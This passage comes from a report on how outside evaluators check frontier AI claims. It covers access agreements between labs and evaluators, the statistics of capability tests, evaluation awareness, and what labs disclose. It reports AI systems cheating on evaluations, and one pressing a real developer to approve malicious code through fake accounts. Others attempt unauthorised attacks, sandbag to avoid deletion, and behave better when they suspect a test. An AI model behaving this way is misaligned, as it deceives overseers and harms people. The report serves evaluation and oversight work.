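The levels also combine access to the model with access to information, but some claims require much more of one than the other. METR's October review depended on unusually full information, and white-box access to the weights would have added little to what it learned about monitoring. An evaluator checking whether fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals needs extensive access to the model but little information. Stating the two separately is therefore clearer, along with the time allowed, which Charnock and colleagues treat as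 a third aspect of access. White-box access for three days could easily be less useful than black-box access for a month. A description such as "Black-box, substantial information, 15 working days" is more informative than "AL1" or "AL2".

### METR inside Anthropic

The most extensive arrangement with public terms began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though METR is there by invitation and lacks bank examiners' legal powers.

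The team's access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The access mainly excludes customers' data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic reasons that a leak of the architecture would be damaging and that the architecture usually has little bearing on risk, but it can approve access when it does matter. METR must keep the six separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

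METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, but it decides which passages belong in them. METR can say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified and what access it had. Other evaluators currently work with Anthropic on narrower terms. At the lowest of the company's three tiers, they see only what a specific project requires and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

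It is too early to say how well the new terms work. METR wrote its October review under an older agreement, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, although Anthropic did neither. METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the two reports METR published on 5 November, so those reports don't test the narrower redaction rules announced for the embedded team.

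### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal activity of AI models. Each organisation has its own assignment, and the terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of theirs, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two.

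| Evaluator and company | People and duration | Subject | What they can reach | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safeguards | Internal tools and systems, much as the company's risk team can | Its own analysis, without approval; redactions in fixed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; redaction of confidential information |
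| METR at OpenAI | A first phase covering one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records | Findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
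| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers working inside the company | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal activity | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment shows how an evaluator can make a vague assurance more testable. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim needs different evidence. Apollo needs training data and checkpoints to examine the first, and records of what models have done inside the company to examine the third. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt.

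Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the publication terms bar it from publishing results about that model. People outside the company can't otherwise test such a model, so the public loses the findings it is least able to get elsewhere. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can still act on the findings.

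Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an accurate but embarrassing statement out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing, but not what. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

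OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle it had already announced in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers accept similar delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A delay is harder to defend when assessors find that a company's risk assessment was wrong, since attackers gain nothing from knowing that. 春夏冬 lists no comparable waiting period among the terms Anthropic agreed with METR.

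### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had already promised to do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the promise as "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

The November terms don't meet that description. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx added that employees are useful because they point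 out what an evaluator has missed, and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to them.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord that OpenAI signed, but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his claim that it was an overpromise.

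OpenAI's programme has one advantage over Anthropic's in that it brings in four organisations with different methods, while Anthropic has given only METR its highest level of access, although it wants others to join. However, METR's team can follow a suspicion from one part of Anthropic to another, whereas an assessor at OpenAI may find that the next document it needs is outside its assignment. OpenAI's narrower terms may be enough to check a specific claim about one training run, but they are not enough to check a claim about the whole company, such as that none of its models has caused a serious incident.

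Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 ways for governments to help embedded evaluators, including with access. Until governments act, each company can decide what "embedded" means.

### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects that letting evaluators into a company doesn't in itself make their results useful. An evaluator could spend months inside and still use a poor test, or read thousands of documents without finding anything that would settle the claim.

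Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that their results are hard to compare if they all use different methods, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators may also test only the model inside an AI agent, which combines a model with other software. A weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one, and an evaluator with full access to the model's weights will still miss this without testing the whole agent.

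Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet justify the talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores on existing tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Even an evaluator with complete access would face the same problem.

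METR's own experience supports this. Much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment of Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too, so better access alone would not have resolved the question.

The evaluators' best answer is that access is necessary but not sufficient. Two recent METR reviews give some support for this, because in both cases METR had enough access to disagree with Anthropic on something important. In its October review, METR reached a less favourable view of Anthropic's monitoring because it had seen material missing from the public report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early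 warning threshold. For that review, METR used a private version of the report and other internal data.

Evaluators also try to show how far their access limits their conclusions. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo has secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain its working conditions and what it couldn't assess. These disclosures help readers decide how much weight to give a finding, but they can't make a weak test stronger. Evidence of safety comes from what evaluators tested and found, so the critics are right that a company shouldn't be able to cite the number of evaluators in its offices instead.

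### Terms to settle before work begins

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before the company announces the partnership. After that, walking away is costly for both sides, and the evaluator may have already spent months preparing. The two sides should agree on the following in writing:

1. The exact claim, the versions of the model it covers, and what result would count against it. If the developer changes the model during the work, it should tell the evaluator at once.
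2. The models, tools, documents and employees that the evaluator can reach. The agreement should set a deadline for answering requests for more access and let the evaluator publish any refusals.
3. A minimum number of working days, counted from when the access starts working. Time lost to broken accounts or missing files should be added back.
4. The grounds on which the developer can reject a member of the evaluator's staff. Security and conflicts of interest are reasonable grounds, but a history of criticising the company is not.
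5. Whether employees can approach the evaluator privately, and how it can use what they say. Employees need protection from retaliation, or the most useful ones will stay silent.
6. The kinds of information that the developer can redact, who decides in a disputed case, and whether the evaluator can say that a redaction affected its conclusions.
7. The longest permitted delay before publication, with a separate and shorter limit for findings that don't help attackers.
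8. Who hears disputes, and who receives the unredacted report. A committee of the board is better than the team under review.
9. Whom the evaluator can warn if it discovers an urgent danger, including people outside the company.
10. What each side can say if the work ends early.

Few evaluators will get everything on this list. They should be least willing to give up the right to describe the conditions they worked under, including refusals, redactions and an early end to the work. An evaluator with narrow access can still write an honest report if it can say how narrow the access was. Otherwise, readers may mistake a limited check for a thorough one.

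## Running the tests and knowing what the results show

After agreeing on terms with the developer, an evaluator has to turn the claim into a test. This involves defining the ability, choosing tasks, drawing out the model's best performance, measuring how well people do on the same tasks, scoring the results and estimating the error. A mistake at any step can produce a precise number that has little to do with the claim.

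### From a claim to a score

A capability threshold has to be defined exactly enough for two people to agree on whether a result meets it. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. An evaluator who tests only for unknown flaws could wrongly report that a model is below the threshold. The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as "many" and "well-protected".

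The cheapest cybersecurity tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a small, vulnerable system. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* describes these puzzles as unrealistic, not very complex, and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model must link many steps into a complete attack. Ranges are expensive, so an evaluator may have a hundred puzzles but only a few ranges.

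Designers also have to guess which tasks a model will find hard. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did slightly better on Hard than on Medium. Either there were too few tasks to separate the tiers, or the tiers reflect what people find difficult. In both cases, a model that struggles with Medium tasks may still be able to do Hard ones.

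A *human baseline* shows how a model's score compares with human performance. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a task that AISI said could take an expert about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. Timing several experts would provide stronger evidence than an estimate. The experts also need tools comparable to the model's and a reason to try hard. If they get one attempt each and the model gets ten, the comparison favours the model.

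Evaluators then have to check that each recorded success is real. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It built an automated monitor to detect cheating and checked the monitor against examples people had found by hand. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the detected rates as lower bounds.

False passes matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the automatic grader passes all 10 but also 2% of the failures. It will record about 30 successes, of which about 20 are wrong. A person can read 30 transcripts in a day or two, so there is little excuse for publishing the uncorrected figure.

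### Drawing out the model's best performance

A success that survives these checks shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure might mean only that the evaluator didn't elicit the model's best performance.

Elicitation usually starts with a run using a standard prompt and basic tools. The evaluator then reads the failed attempts and sorts them by cause. Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 tasks. It refused 25, a tool crashed in 15, it ran out of its computing allowance in 20, and it made real mistakes in the other 20. The score is 20%, but fixing the first three problems could raise it to as much as 80%.

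The evaluator next runs the tasks again with changes that may each raise the score, such as a version of the model without refusals, better tools, a larger allowance, several attempts at each task or a little extra training. The evaluator should develop these improvements on separate practice tasks. Otherwise it may tailor the prompt to the answers of the final test and overstate the model's ability.

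The computing allowance matters a great deal for models that can work for hours. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable models appear, how difficult a task they can complete and how fast frontier capabilities seem to be advancing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, whereas AISI has let models use 100 million on one of its cyber ranges.

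To decide when to stop, an evaluator can plot the model's score against the effort put into the test. If success rises from 10% to 20% and then 40% as the effort grows tenfold each time, 40% is a lower bound, because the score is still climbing. If the score stays at 20% through two tenfold increases and several changes of prompt and tools, the evaluator has better grounds for thinking that 20% is close to the model's limit. A criminal may spend $10,000 on a task that the evaluator tested with $50, so a report that a model can't do something should state the budget, the methods the testers tried and the hours they spent.

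### What 50 failures leave open

Even with good elicitation, chance affects the result. Suppose a model fails all 50 independent attempts at a dangerous task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 6% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

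Six per cent sounds reassuring, but a user can try again. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all 50 test attempts about 8% of the time. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report no successes in 50 attempts, even though a user with 100 attempts would be almost certain to succeed at least once. More testing lowers the upper bound on the success rate slowly. Bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and at that rate a user with 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

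How much a rare success matters depends on the danger. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can try as often as they like and will know at once when an attempt works. Someone breaking into a guarded network may alert the defenders with the first failure. A novice trying to make a toxin may be unable to tell correct instructions from wrong ones, so a rare success would be hard to use.

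The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the same faulty tool ruined all 50, they provide little more evidence than one attempt. And 50 attempts at one task give no error estimate for other tasks, even similar-looking ones. If a model passes 60 of 100 benchmark tasks, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Running each task ten times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but doesn't make up for having only 100 tasks.

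Results from long, expensive tests are especially noisy. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement came from a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which the newer checkpoint solved in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had solved it.

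Counting steps gives evaluators more information from the same ten runs. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would not know how far a model got if it always stopped partway.

Evaluators can also save money by adding attempts only where the result is still uncertain, as AISI's tool optstop does. They need to set the stopping rule beforehand, because their published figure will be biased if they can stop when they see a result they like.

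### Contamination, selective reporting and unequal conditions

*Contamination* means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. An evaluator can check for it by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets. Suppose a model scores 82% on 200 old questions and 70% on 200 new ones. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is probably not due to chance, but the new questions may be harder. If people, or a model trained before either set existed, do equally well on both, contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

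A high score on a public test is less informative than the same score on new material. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also tested the model on more recently disclosed flaws, and that the model discovered two previously unknown ones during the testing. A flaw that nobody knew about can't have been in the training data, so those discoveries are better evidence of the model's ability than the perfect score is.

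*Selective reporting* can mislead even when every published number is correct. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model, and each score has a standard error of two points, the best score will be about four points above the true average through luck alone. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the LMArena leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models. Charnock and colleagues point out that lasting access to the same model lets outsiders repeat the tests, which makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

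Unequal conditions can make a comparison between two models meaningless even when nobody has hidden anything. On The Last Ones, AISI averaged ten runs of up to 100 million tokens for some models. For others, it had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. AISI marks on its chart where the number of runs drops. Without that mark, a reader could mistake a change in the sample for a change in ability.

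### Why independent results differ from developers' figures

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025, it got about 10%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large on sets of this size. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools, more computing per question, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI used. OpenAI had said that it used heavy computing to get the higher score, and an employee later explained that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Both the model and the amount of computing therefore differed between the two tests, and the lower score was for the version that customers could buy.

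The cause was simpler for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta also released in April 2025. Meta advertised second place on LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. It had entered an "experimental" version optimised for conversation, as it mentioned in its release materials. When LMArena then added the version that the public could download, that version came 32nd. The second-place ranking was based on real votes, but for a version that customers couldn't get.

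The cause of a more recent difference, concerning Astra, is less clear. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that the model had chained several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved none of the challenges in the top tier, Elite. The two results are compatible, because the targets were different and a model with a low success rate can still succeed once, but they give opposite impressions of how Astra performs against strong defences. OpenAI and Irregular could find out why the results differ by testing the same targets with the same tools and allowance.

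An evaluator can usually trace a difference between its score and the developer's by changing one condition at a time. It first runs its own questions on the exact version the developer tested, then adopts the developer's prompt and tools, then its allowance, and finally its scoring rule. If the score jumps from 10% to 22% when the allowance changes, the allowance explains most of the difference. Unless the developer keeps the old version available and discloses its settings, the evaluator can report the difference but not its cause.

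### The UK institute's hardest network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test of the second way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, a complete attack on a well-protected target. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to find out whether models could discover and exploit a path into a company network where none had been deliberately planted. AISI's earlier cyber ranges had all contained a planted weakness.

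AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
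|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline, and a cost of $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the median time. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A proper human baseline would time skilled attackers on the same network.

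GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which puts its lower bound at 76%. The results therefore show that the newer model is faster and cheaper, but not that it is more reliable. An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable if, as AISI says, the fault had nothing to do with the model.

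These bounds apply to only one network. Running the same test 12 times shows how reliably the model can break into Zero Energy, but AISI would need to test a dozen different networks to estimate how often the model could break into similar ones. Sol's failures are also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Thesis9 reports that AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

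Several conditions of the test affect what it can support:

| Condition | What it implies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The result describes the model's ability, not what an ordinary user can do with the public product |
| No planted route, and a new network | The models had to find their own way in, and could not have memorised a solution |
| Automatic security controls but no human defenders | The test can't show whether the models would avoid detection or keep their access on a live network |
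| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems | The attack began partway in, as if an intruder already had a foothold |
| No internet access | The models couldn't look up information or download tools, which may have held them back |
| A smaller network than most companies have, with no cloud systems or real users | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search through |
| A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Later changes could alter the result for the released model |

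The setup error matters most for the Critical rating, because OpenAI's definition requires an attack from start to finish. The models had no login details, but they skipped part of the work of getting in. AISI's test is therefore strong evidence that they can take over a protected network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can gain that foothold. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

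AISI nevertheless concludes that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, partly because of how the models worked. According to Thesis9, they formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is directly relevant to the requirement that the attack be new. AISI also treats the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities, which is correct because the models passed the test every time.

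AISI's blog post on the results (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Nobody can calculate a rate of progress from the two results, because AISI can't say exactly how much harder the new network is. AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead.

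### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines what a model chooses to do rather than what it is able to do.

A model may consider that it might be in a test without being able to tell tests from real use. To interpret the 96%, an evaluator also needs to know how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it does so 90% of the time, the thought hardly distinguishes the two. Someone using it to sort an equal mix of tests and ordinary work would be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the rate in ordinary work is 5%, the model can tell them apart very well.

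Anthropic measured something narrower in its own tests of Mythos 5.2, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. It examined the model's internal activity for signs that the model both treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 96% and 43% don't conflict, because they measure different things in different tests. Cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little indication of how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

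Evaluators who only read a model's written reasoning will miss many cases in which it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A model's internal activity can reveal more. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used simple classifiers on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 to separate test prompts from real ones. This shows that the network represents the difference, but it doesn't show that the difference affects its answers.

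### Effects on measured behaviour

Evaluators can test most directly whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts normally, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line about a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, on the one task where a change seemed most likely to show, and calls the findings very tentative. Evaluators could still use this method to measure the effect that cheema wants Anthropic to report.

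*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert misbehaviour and adding awareness reduced it. If this holds for newer models, they are likely to behave better in an obvious test than elsewhere.

But other changes to a test can have equally large effects. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI simulation in which rewording the instructions reduced unauthorised attacks from 60 in 499 samples to 2 in 500. An evaluator who compares two models, or a test with real use, has to keep the instructions the same before attributing any difference to awareness of being tested.

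During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could lower the rate of misbehaviour, so they would need paired runs like peralice's to tell which one did.

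*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. In recreations of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

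### Effects on measured ability

None of these experiments shows that awareness made a model less able. Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts when it saw the line about a benchmark, but it didn't lose any skill. If a model recognises a capability test and tries as hard as it can, its awareness doesn't damage the result and may even help the evaluator.

The danger for a capability test is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and there is some evidence that models can do it without being told to. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. The test would have recorded the model as unable to do something it could do. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

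Evaluators can't yet detect sandbagging reliably. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform in certain conditions, and another tried ten methods of identifying them. The second team couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Training a model on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. This matters less if the evaluator only wants to know what the model can do, since the higher score is the more relevant one in either case.

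Sandbagging casts doubt on reports that a model lacks an ability, but it can hardly weaken a positive result. The Astra models broke into Zero Energy, whatever they suspected about it, and holding back could only have made their scores too low. When an evaluator reports no successes in 50 attempts, the 6% bound applies to the model's behavior in the test, and to its best performance only if it was trying to succeed.

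Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests must allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, or the results will stop showing how models behave in use. An evaluator checking a claim that a model lacks an ability can start by comparing the failure with the model's other scores. If a model with strong results in chemistry and general laboratory planning does far worse than expected on one dangerous biology task, the evaluator should suspect weak elicitation or sandbagging. The evaluator can then train the model briefly on similar tasks and test it again. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have white-box access partly because a model's awareness of its circumstances may not appear in its written reasoning.

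If the score stays low after all this, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the ability is absent, but it can't express that confidence as a single percentage. The 95% in the earlier calculation accounts only for chance. Nobody has a comparable figure for the possibility that the model was holding back or that better elicitation would have raised the score, so the evaluator should report the statistical bound and its judgement of these other risks separately.

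## Deciding what to disclose: public scrutiny and company secrets

Once an evaluator has finished its tests, it has to settle with the developer how much of the evidence other people can see. They face a dilemma:

1. Checking some capability claims, or forecasting what the next model will do, requires details of a company's data, training methods, compute allocation and efficiency gains.
2. The same details would help competitors, foreign developers and thieves to build comparable models.
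3. If the company publishes the details, it helps those groups. If it withholds them, the public has to take its word.

The third step leaves out a middle course, in which the company shows the details to a few outsiders, who publish their conclusions. But readers then have to trust the outsiders. In November, METR could publish its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but not most of the evidence for it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

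### What each claim would reveal

| Claim | What a checker has to see | Who has to see it | Harm if everyone saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product scored 60% on a benchmark | Settings, prompts, number of attempts, logs | Anyone who wants to repeat the test | Very little, unless the logs give away private questions |
| Training used less than 10^26 FLOP | Job logs, chip-hours, active parameters, token count | An auditor or regulator | Rivals could work out the model's size and running costs |
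| Pretraining loss is within an agreed limit | The raw model, run on a shared text | An auditor; the other parties need only the result | Rivals learn who is ahead in pretraining |
| A new training recipe is ten times as efficient | Code, data and comparison runs | A few evaluators able to rerun the comparison | Rivals copy the recipe, and smaller groups can afford dangerous models |
| AI has doubled the pace of the company's research | Scores of unreleased models, compute allocation, interviews with staff | Embedded evaluators and a regulator | Rivals learn which research pays off |
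| The model can't help a novice make a weapon | Test materials, transcripts, a version without safeguards | Specialists with suitable security | Attackers get instructions, or ways round the filters |
| The next model will stay below a dangerous threshold | Trends across checkpoints, plans for the next training run | Embedded evaluators and a regulator | Rivals learn the company's schedule and strategy |

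In most rows, the harm comes from disclosing the evidence rather than the result. For example, a company can report that its recipe is ten times as efficient without revealing the recipe. Pretraining loss is an exception because rivals would be interested in the number itself.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies withhold information to protect their commercial advantage, prevent misuse and protect national security. Each reason covers different material, and an outsider can test each one differently.

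The commercial reason for withholding information mostly concerns trade secrets. Developers seldom gain much from patenting a training method, because a patent makes the method public and they would struggle to prove that a rival was secretly using it. American law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same method independently. The owner keeps this protection after showing the secret to someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason not to publish a method, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an evaluator. To test a commercial reason, an outsider can ask what a rival would do differently after reading the withheld passage, and whether the company has already told investors or customers the same thing.

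The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the transcript of a successful weapons test or a description of a filter's weak point. An independent specialist can check whether that reason applies to a passage by reading it and explaining what it would let an attacker do that they couldn't do before. The specialist will often find that only the method is dangerous to publish, because a verdict such as "the model substantially helped novices" gives an attacker very little.

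A company can cite national security to withhold material that would help a hostile state, such as details of how it protects its weights. An outsider can ask whether a government body agrees, and whether the company itself handles the material as sensitive. If hundreds of employees can open a document on ordinary laptops, the company will have trouble explaining why one official with a security clearance can't read it.

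An outsider can also check whether a company's redactions favor unflattering statements. Suppose half the factual statements in a report are unflattering to the company, and 30 of the 40 it redacts are unflattering. If the company had ignored how the statements made it look, 30 or more of the 40 would be unflattering in about one report in 900. The result wouldn't prove bad faith, since details of a security failure are both embarrassing and dangerous to publish, but it would justify asking someone independent to read the 30 unflattering statements.

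### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's decision to publish its loss figures "took some consideration" because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

As Mowshowitz points out, the figures suggest that OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then improved a great deal. That would be useful to a rival deciding between pretraining and reinforcement learning. But the rival couldn't copy OpenAI's methods from 13 numbers measured on a text it doesn't have, so the harm to OpenAI was probably real but modest.

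Publishing the figures brought benefits quickly. Raschka discussed them the day they appeared, calling them "great and rare transparency". Two days later, Cotra and Denain published their analysis of the acceleration and listed the further data they would need to interpret it. Others questioned the tokenizer and the choice of test text. A single auditor under a confidentiality agreement might have missed some of these points.

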